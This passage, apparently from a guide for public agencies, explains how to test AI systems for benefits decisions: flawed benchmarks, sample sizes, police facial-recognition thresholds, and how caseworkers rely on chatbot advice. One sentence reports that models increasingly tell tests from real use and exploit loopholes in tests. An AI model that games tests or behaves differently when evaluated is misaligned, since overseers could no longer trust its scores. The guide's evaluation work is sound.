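The best-known reason is contamination. If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers. Bean and colleagues report that models did substantially worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, and they think contamination is the likely cause. A benefits test based on published training quizzes for caseworkers would have the same weakness. NIST tries to prevent this by keeping the questions secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026), a news report from August, gives the institute's description of a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with image analysis.

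Multiple-choice questions also inflate scores, because they give the system a short list that includes the correct answer, which an application for food assistance doesn't. A system that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 70% on average. It may do better still if the options contain clues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features of the questions could predict the answers on some benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some questions.

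A third problem is exact-match scoring, which gives full marks when the final answer matches the answer key. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used it at least partly and 40.7% used nothing else. Rystrøm and colleagues report that over 80% use only exact match, which appears to confuse the two figures. Under this rule, a system that refuses an ineligible applicant for an invented reason gets the same mark as one that gives the true reason, although the law may require the agency to explain its decision correctly.

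Models can also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Why a score can be too low

Scores can also understate how well a system would work for the agency. Old results are the most common cause, since a single update can make a large difference, as the two versions of Claude Fable show. An agency that rejects a system because of last year's score may be rejecting one that is now good enough.

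Weak instructions, too little reasoning and missing tools have the same effect. Kelly and colleagues did not let the models use search or run code, because they wanted to test the models alone. An agency would normally let a system use a calculator and look up the current rulebook. For agents, the design of the surrounding software, or scaffolding, also matters. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, lists scaffolding design among the extra issues that agent tests raise.

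Sometimes the test itself is flawed. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. Accuracy rose significantly when they used only the 26 sound tasks. Exact-match scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong, for example when a system answers "$2,167 a month" and the key contains only "2167". About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review required a structured format, which can be difficult for models.

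The agency can't assume these errors cancel out. A test can be contaminated and also have mistakes in its answer key, and nobody can tell from the score which affected it more.

### Questions for a vendor

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, says better evaluation practices can inform procurement but automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), several researchers behind the reliability study asked NIST to put more weight on repeated runs and reworded questions, and to encourage evaluators to publish full records of what agents did. An agency can ask a vendor for all three.

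Some vendors won't know all the answers, because the company that developed the model ran the test. That is a fair reply, but the agency should then give the score little weight. These are the questions to ask:

1. What was the test, who wrote it, and may we see some questions with the expected answers? Caseworkers can quickly judge whether the questions resemble their work.
2. Which version of the model took the test, with what settings, instructions and tools? Would we get the same system at the price you have quoted?
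3. How many questions were there, and what is the margin of error?
4. How many times did the system attempt each question? Does the score count one attempt, the best of several, or only questions that it got right every time?
5. What happened when you reworded the questions?
6. Could the questions or answers have been in the training data, and how did you check?
7. How did you mark the answers, and did anyone check the reasons as well as the result?
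8. How many errors were wrongful refusals and how many were wrongful approvals?
9. Which types of case did it do worst on, and did results differ between groups of applicants?
10. How did trained caseworkers do on the same questions? Without this, the agency can't compare the score with its baseline.
11. If the task has several steps, how often did the system complete all of it correctly without help?
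12. May we have the result for each question and a full record of what the system did?
13. Will you run the system on past cases that we choose and that you haven't seen?

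## Building a test for the task

An agency that wants to see the vendor's system run on past cases needs a good set of cases and a way to interpret the results. Most of the preparation is clerical and legal work that a benefits office can do itself, with some help from a statistician.

### Choosing the cases

The agency should begin with a random sample of real applications from the past year. Each should have the same chance of selection, including those with missing pages, blurred photographs or a letter from an employer who pays in cash. Leaving out such files would make the test easier than the job. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly argue that the mix of tasks in a benchmark should match the mix in real work. They also warn that nearly half of recent benchmarks add machine-written examples to a small set of real ones, which can inflate scores.

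The hypothetical agency can reuse the 2,000 applications from its baseline, 1,400 of them from eligible people. It knows what its caseworkers decided on each one, so it can compare the AI's decisions with theirs on the same files, and neither side gets easier cases. The vendor must not have seen these files before the test.

A random sample will contain few of the cases where a mistake would be worst. Suppose the agency worries most about refusing an eligible household with no income or savings, and 5,000 such households apply each year. The sample will include only about 100 of them, so the agency draws another 300 at random from earlier applications of this kind. It reports the results for these 300 separately, because adding them to the main sample would distort the overall error rate.

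### Settling the right answers

To build the answer key, two experienced officials should decide each file without seeing the original decision or each other's answer, and a third should settle any disagreement. The original decisions can't serve as the key because caseworkers get some of them wrong. The officials should record the income figure and the rule that decided the case as well as the outcome, so that the agency can spot a correct refusal made for the wrong reason. If the law allows either outcome, the agency should mark the file as open and report it separately.

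Even a few mistakes in the answer key matter when error rates are low. If 14 of the 1,400 applicants marked as eligible were really ineligible, a perfect system would refuse all 14 and seem to have a wrongful refusal rate of 1%. Experts should therefore recheck files where the AI's decision differs from the key. They should also recheck a random sample of files where the two match, since otherwise every correction would favour the AI.

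### Fixing the pass mark

The agency should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result, because a manager who has already paid for a system will find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

An AI system that makes as many mistakes as caseworkers could be worth having if it decides in a day instead of three weeks. No test can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so statisticians use a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest amount by which the new method may be worse than the old one. The AI system passes only if the test rules out a larger shortfall.

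Using a non-inferiority margin is much stricter than asking whether the test found a "significant difference" between the AI and staff. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so under that rule an agency could pass almost any system by testing it on very few cases. With the margin, a system usually fails a small test, because the test can't rule out a large shortfall.

The agency should think about the margin in terms of households. An increase of one percentage point in wrongful refusals would leave 700 more eligible households without assistance each year. Suppose the agency considers wrongful refusals more harmful than wrongful approvals, so it allows half a point for refusals, or 350 households, and two points for approvals, or 600 households.

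### How many cases are enough

Suppose a manager runs a quick test on 200 eligible applicants, and the system wrongly refuses five. That 2.5% error rate looks better than the caseworkers' 4%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%. The system might be much better than the staff or noticeably worse.

The number of cases needed for a given precision is approximately 3.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*², where *p* is the expected error rate and *m* is the margin of error (the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval). For an error rate of 2.5% and a margin of error of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 0.01², or about 940 eligible cases. Because 70% of applicants are eligible, the agency would have to draw about 1,340 applications. Halving the margin of error would require four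 times as many cases.

Narrow non-inferiority margins also require many cases. With a half-point margin, the test would need several thousand eligible cases to give a system exactly as accurate as the caseworkers even a 50% chance of passing. With 1,400, the agency will probably pass only a system that is more accurate than its staff.

Severe errors are rare, so the test may find none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 cases rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of cases.

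These limits matter for the households with no income. If the system wrongly refuses none of the 300, the true rate could still be 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 such households each year. Finding no wrong refusals among 3,000 would lower that possible number to five, but if two experts each spend half an hour on every file, the reviews alone would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

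### Running the test

Before the test, the agency should freeze the system and record the exact version of the model, the instructions, the rulebook, the settings and any connected software. If any of these changes, it should start again. Results from another version or product are a poor substitute. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of the face-recognition software behind the Police National Database because police use that version. The vendor had reached version 5.9 and said its upgrades had improved accuracy and reduced bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* notes that an accuracy figure cited for Essex Police's live cameras came from a test of software that Essex doesn't use.

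The vendor will need some cases to configure the system, and these must be separate from the test files. If staff adjust the instructions after a failed test and run the same files again, they are fitting the system to those files. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A system with a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

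The agency should run every case several times to measure consistency. It should decide in advance to score only the first run, because an applicant would normally get only one decision. Repeat runs add no information about applicants outside the test set, so 200 cases run five times still count as 200 cases.

The agency should also record what each run costs. Rystrøm and colleagues explain that this depends on the price per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) and on how many tokens the task takes. A larger model usually costs more per token but may need fewer tokens, so the agency can't tell from the price list which model will be cheaper.

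### Checking what the system did

If an agent can update files, book interviews or start payments, the test should check its actions as well as its final message. An agent might tell an applicant that it has booked an interview when the calendar shows no booking. It might also approve the right household but close that household's separate childcare claim by mistake. Rystrøm and colleagues note that agents can take several consequential actions before a person notices.

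The agency should give the agent a copy of the case-management system that can't send letters or money. After each run, a program compares the changes in the copy with those the experts expected. The run passes only if the agent made every required change and no others. Staff should also check the log for actions the agent tried and failed to take, such as opening an unrelated applicant's file.

Scoring each stage separately helps find the cause of a failure. AutoPenBench, which tests whether agents can break into computer systems, splits the work into five connected stages. The benefits agency could likewise score document reading, income calculation, rule selection and the decision separately, as long as it also reports how often the whole process succeeds.

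### The benefits agency's results

The invented agency runs the AI on its 2,000 files. On the first run the results are:

| | Caseworkers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, out of 1,400 eligible | 56 (4%) | 35 (2.5%) |
| Wrongly approved, out of 600 ineligible | 36 (6%) | 54 (9%) |
| All wrong decisions, out of 2,000 | 92 (4.6%) | 89 (4.45%) |
| Wrongful refusals a year at this rate | 2,800 | 1,750 |
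| Wrongful approvals a year at this rate | 1,800 | 2,700 |

The overall accuracy is almost the same, but the AI would wrongly refuse 1,050 fewer households a year and wrongly approve 900 more.

To compare the AI with the caseworkers on the same files, the agency counts the cases that only one of them got wrong. Among eligible applicants, only the caseworkers were wrong 41 times, only the AI was wrong 20 times, and both were wrong 15 times. The AI's wrongful refusal rate is 1.5 points lower, with an interval of about 0.4 to 2.6 points, so it passes on wrongful refusals. Among ineligible applicants, only the AI was wrong 38 times, only the caseworkers were wrong 20 times, and both were wrong 16 times. The AI's wrongful approval rate is 3 points higher, with an interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Because that interval includes shortfalls of more than two points, the AI fails on wrongful approvals.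 Deciding whether the AI is ready includes deciding how to weigh these two results.

In the five repeated runs, the AI refused 20 eligible applicants every time and another 30 in some runs but not others. Whether those 30 households got food assistance would depend on chance.

The agency then breaks the errors down by group. Of the 140 eligible applicants with irregular income, the AI wrongly refused 14, or 10%, while the caseworkers wrongly refused 28. The interval for the AI is roughly 6% to 16%, so the agency knows that this group is at higher risk but not by how much. Error rates for smaller groups are even harder to estimate. If 70 of the eligible applicants applied in Spanish and the AI wrongly refused none of them, its true error rate for that group could still be about 4%. An agency that needs to know more should draw extra Spanish applications at random and report them separately,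 as it did with the households with no income.

### Police facial recognition and the choice of threshold

A test of police software in Britain shows how much a result can depend on one setting. Police submit an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software searches about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. It scores each comparison for similarity and returns the closest candidates above a chosen threshold. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigator must check any match.

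The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes its test of the software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, with similar numbers of women and men and substantial numbers of Asian, Black and White people. It then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally by sex and among those three ethnic groups.

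The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the correct person was the top candidate in all but three of the 3,513. But without a threshold the software returns somebody even when the right person isn't there, so the searches for absent people matter just as much. This table shows how often those searches returned a false match:

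| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

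At a threshold of 0.80, searches for women who were not in the database returned a false match 9.9% of the time for Black women and 0.1% of the time for White women. False matches harm the people wrongly listed, who usually belong to the same group as the person in the image. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people.

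The figures for small groups are less precise than you would expect from the number of searches. The 60 Black women would account for about 590 searches if they gave as many pictures as everyone else. Pictures of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together, so the laboratory's standard error for this group at 0.80 is 2.6 points, about twice what 590 unrelated searches would give. The interval is approximately 5% to 15%.

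This also affects how the laboratory defines fairness. It counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, and it found no significant differences in false matches at 0.85. But the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people, and a larger test might well have found a significant difference. A non-inferiority margin would be a better standard, because the system would pass only if the test ruled out a gap larger than the police were willing to accept.

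Error rates in real use could be higher than in the test, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and the national database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test. In a separate test of live cameras that Biometric Update reported, the false match rate rose from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 5,700 when the list of wanted people grew tenfold.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. If the searches followed arrest numbers, the laboratory calculates that Black women's share would be 9% and White men's would be 29%. An agency therefore needs each group's error rate to see how the system treats that group, and the actual mix of cases to estimate how many people the system would harm.

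The police had no agreed pass mark when they first learned that their facial recognition software was biased. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The drop doesn't show how many correct identifications the police lost, because an unknown number of the missing matches were false. Choosing a threshold by the number of leads favors settings that return more people, whether or not they are the right ones.

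The Home Office and police chiefs wouldn't disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says the operational setting returns the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's test, that rate would correspond to a threshold of around 0.80 or lower, at which false matches were common for some groups. The intended replacement is made by Idemia, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of it says that some settings give high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

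The laboratory tested only the software, not the people who check its matches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was not evidence, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. The inspectors also found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces, which the laboratory's photographs did not represent.

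Live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, has better published results. A 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's system found no significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge noted. At 0.58 and 0.56 the test found a significant imbalance, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. These thresholds can't be compared with those in the table because each program has its own scale.

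POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct at the 0.6 threshold. That is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but it doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

### Georgetown's experiments with benefits rules

The nearest public equivalent to the benefits agency's test comes from Georgetown University's Digital Government Hub. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which the Hub published in March 2025, describes four experiments on the rules for SNAP and for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The experiments used models from 2024 and covered seven states.

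In one experiment, ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o answered questions such as whether someone with a given income could get SNAP in Alaska, and two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The three systems averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. Their answers were least up to date on questions that stated an income, where the answer depends on the current income limit.

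The researchers then used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searched the states' official manuals for passages that seemed relevant and gave them to GPT-4o with each question. Across 228 answers, average accuracy was between 4.2 and 5.0 for every state and programme, while completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. In the worst case, when asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia, the model listed conditions that included being aged 53 to 59 and joining a work programme. It had apparently treated the rules about work requirements as the rules for the whole programme.

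These scores aren't error rates, although the researchers converted them to percentages. Georgia's 4.26 for SNAP accuracy became 85%, but an answer could score 4 by being "more accurate than inaccurate", and a completely wrong one scored 1, which converts to 20%. An agency that wants to know how many people a system would wrongly refuse should mark each decision right or wrong. The two markers weren't experts in the states' policies, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked test cases written by policy experts.

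A third experiment did compare the model's answers with verified values. The researchers wrote a template of SNAP rules and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Using only its training, the model correctly filled in nearly all the rules that are the same across states, but none of the income and asset limits. With the manuals, it filled in almost everything correctly. One of the few errors was about how long an approval lasts in Georgia, and it occurred because the researchers' document collection lacked the relevant passage. The model tended to respond as if the answer was somewhere in the text it had.

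In the last experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that determines whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. With simple instructions, the program ran but was unstable. It could stop with an error for applicants aged 16 or 17, because it relied on their school status without collecting it. Detailed instructions produced the best program, but its results were only partly correct. The researchers had expected that splitting the work into a summary, an outline and then code would help, but details disappeared at each stage and the final program didn't run.

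Models have improved greatly since then, especially at programming, and a current one would very probably write a program that works. How much they have improved on state benefits rules is much less certain, because there is little direct evidence. Even a better model can't apply a rule that is missing from the documents it receives, although it may be more likely to notice that the rule is missing.

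The Georgetown researchers published their prompts, scores and marking guides, and suggest repeating the experiments as new models appear. An agency could run the template experiment on its own rulebook in a few days, and it would be sensible to do so before paying experts to review 2,000 files. The experiment would show whether a system can find the rules, but the agency would still have to test whether the system applies them correctly to real applicants.

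## Testing the AI with the staff who will use it

A test on past files measures the AI alone, but most agencies plan to have a person check its output before it takes effect. At the invented agency, the AI wrongly approved 9% of ineligible applicants, compared with 6% for caseworkers. Having a caseworker sign off on every decision would solve this only if caseworkers notice when the AI is wrong and accept its proposals when it is right.

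Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when a caseworker signs an approval based on a miscalculated income. Under-reliance means ignoring AI advice that is right, as when a caseworker refuses a family the system had correctly proposed to approve. The same person can make both mistakes, so telling staff to trust the system more, or less, will often reduce one mistake and increase the other.

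### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The closest published experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), concerns the same kind of benefit. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The experiment studied caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but don't decide applications.

The researchers first created 770 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. They took the topics from federal data on errors that state agencies make, such as applying the wrong deduction, and used GPT-4 to draft the questions. Experts who had audited SNAP cases in two states then revised the questions, and two of them confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for an older client on Social Security,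 but no for someone under 60 without a disability.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers, with about four years' experience on average, each answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, creating ten levels of chatbot accuracy from 53% to 100%. Results from this design should stay useful longer than those from a test of one model, because they show how people respond to advice of a given quality, whichever model produces it.

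Caseworkers without help, the control group, got 49% of the answers right, while guessing would have given 20% to 25%. Caseworkers averaged 57% with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate. That highest average was 27 points above the control group's.

Staff accuracy levelled off once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. Anyone who copied the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, about 20 points more than the caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The exact point where it begins is uncertain, because only five to eight people saw each level of chatbot accuracy below 96%.

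The caseworkers apparently could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement with good and bad chatbots did not differ significantly. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. The typical question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

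Real use would probably go less well, because the experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and nobody had to work out what to ask. The researchers also tested a chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services. Caseworkers have used this chatbot in a field pilot. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. Caseworkers ask open questions, so 76% is the more realistic figure.

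### The break-even accuracy

An average gain can hide harm on some questions. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. This table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly, and adds a break-even accuracy that follows from their figures:

| Questions | After a wrong suggestion | No suggestion | After a right suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
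|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% | 17% |
| All (35) | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% | 36% |

The break-even accuracy is the chatbot accuracy at which its suggestions neither raise nor lower staff accuracy. Suppose staff accuracy is *w* after a wrong suggestion, *n* with no suggestion and *c* after a right one. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the questions, staff will be right on a share *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. Setting this equal to *n* gives *a* = (*n* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*). For easy questions, that is (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or 81%.

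Suppose a chatbot is right 76% of the time on easy and hard questions alike. On the easy ones, its suggestions would lower staff accuracy from 75% to 72%, because a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy far more than a right one raises it. On the hard ones, staff accuracy would rise from 22% to 55%. The chatbot would be ready for only the hard questions, so an agency could reasonably limit it to topics that staff find difficult. The agency would first have to measure the chatbot's accuracy on each kind of question, because chatbots, like staff, may do better on the easy ones.

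The 81% is rough because it rests on four questions, and because the researchers sorted questions by difficulty using the control group's scores. Some questions probably count as easy partly because the control group was lucky, which makes the break-even look too high. If caseworkers would really get 70% of the easy questions right without help, the break-even falls to 72%. The same effect makes the hard questions look harder than they are, but even if caseworkers got 30% of them right without help, the break-even would be only 31%.

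The numbers are less certain than the general lesson that the better staff are at a task, the more accurate an AI must be to help them. The invented agency's caseworkers are right 95.4% of the time without AI. If they were right 98% of the time after a correct proposal but only 60% of the time after a wrong one, the AI would have to be right 93% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. An AI that was right on 90% of applications would make these caseworkers less accurate, although a chatbot of that quality greatly helped the nonprofit staff.

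### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Users with no training may also not know what to tell the AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

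When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a condition.

Information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

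None of the usual substitutes for human testers predicted how well people would do with the models. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions, but people using them scored below 20% on the test scenarios. When the researchers had an AI play the patient, it did better than real people, and its results did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. An agency that plans to offer a chatbot to applicants therefore needs to test it with applicants.

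Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are more than two years old. Newer models ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. No published trial seems to have repeated the design with current models, but a more recent study covers part of the problem. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of five possible diagnoses. Clinicians compared 517 of the lists with the diagnoses users had received from their own healthcare providers. The four interviewing versions listed the provider's diagnosis 72% to 78% of the time, and each did significantly better than the version that let the user lead.

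Better interviewing can therefore recover much of what users leave out. But Google's researchers scored the AI's list, not what users decided to do after reading it, so the second point of failure in the British trial remains untested.

Users with some training can gain a lot from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with an AI model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the AI got it right and none of the others did. Similarly, in the caseworker experiment, correct advice helped most on questions that people could rarely answer alone.

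### Whether people and AI do better together

Results vary so much between experiments that a summary of many is useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

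The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that used the same screen layout and an AI with 73% accuracy. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

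Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of results that included the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. Still, the overall pattern is fairly convincing because two separate sets of studies agree.

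*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a better AI can lower joint performance if workers overrate it and cut their own effort too far. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a careful reviewer catches four errors in five, which leaves 2% of cases wrong. If a new version is wrong in only 5% of cases but the reviewer relaxes and catches one error in five, 4% will be wrong. This result is theoretical, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles didn't seem to adjust their reliance to the AI's quality at all. But an agency that upgrades its system can't assume that its staff will review the new version as carefully as the old one.

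### The dispute over human review

Many governments treat human review as the main safeguard for AI decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require such review and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. If so, requiring oversight may do harm by reassuring the public, helping agencies adopt flawed tools that might otherwise have met more resistance, and shifting blame from vendors and managers to the person who signed off on the decision. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt a tool.

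In the caseworker experiment, staff who could answer easy questions on their own gave the wrong answer most of the time when the chatbot was wrong, and they had no sense of how often it was wrong. Yet neither Canada's directive nor the American memorandum M-25-21 sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

Defenders of human review answer that it works when somebody designs it properly and measures the result. They can point out that most experiments put people in a poor position to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten of the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better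 of the person or the AI alone, by 0.3. When they received explanations without feedback, it did worse by 0.31. The first effect could easily be zero, and no study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the idea is promising but still needs a direct test.

Caseworkers in a benefits office also get little feedback. A caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal learns of the mistake only if the family appeals, and one who signs a wrongful approval may never find out. Their everyday review therefore resembles the experiments in which review did badly. The agency would have to create the feedback itself, for example by having staff practise on past files with known answers.

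Another common improvement is to cite sources for the AI's advice so that staff can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw an AI's answer with citations, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But wrong advice was more persuasive when the citations seemed to support it. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where the citations didn't seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they did. The numbers are small, but an agency should probably expect the same effect if its system quotes a real passage of the rulebook that doesn't apply to the case.

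There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An official can hear an applicant's side and answer for the decision, and in some places the law requires a person's involvement. Green's argument leaves those reasons intact, but they don't make the decisions more accurate. On accuracy, both sides want evidence that a particular kind of review works. They differ on what to assume when nobody has checked, and Green has the better case on that point. An agency that hasn't measured its reviewers' performance shouldn't accept a less accurate AI on the grounds that somebody will check its output.

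Staff can also split a task with the AI instead of reviewing its every proposal. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the studies with divided work may differ in other ways too. The invented agency could try having the AI calculate income from pay slips while caseworkers apply the rules, and compare that with having caseworkers check a finished decision.

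### What to measure

The agency needs to measure the share of the AI's errors that staff catch, the share of its correct advice they reject, and the time they take per case. Counting how often staff overrule the AI isn't enough. The invented agency's AI is right on about 95.6% of applications, so a perfect reviewer would accept about that share of its proposals, and someone who signs nearly everything without reading would have a similar acceptance rate.

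Measuring the first figure requires staff to review files where the AI is known to be wrong. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 errors, and the agency's test on 2,000 files produced 89. The agency could mix those with 801 files the AI got right, so that one proposal in ten is wrong. A higher share of errors would make the test shorter but might make staff more alert than usual. Twenty randomly chosen caseworkers would split the 890 files and decide them with the AI's proposals, and another twenty would split the same files and decide them without the proposals. At half an hour per file, that is about three days' work each. Nobody should get a file they decided the first time.

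Physicians in the dermatology study gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which shows who changed their mind. But committing to an answer first may make people less likely to follow the AI than they would be in daily work, where the AI's proposal is already on the screen. Comparing two separate groups, one with the AI and one without, matches the real process better.

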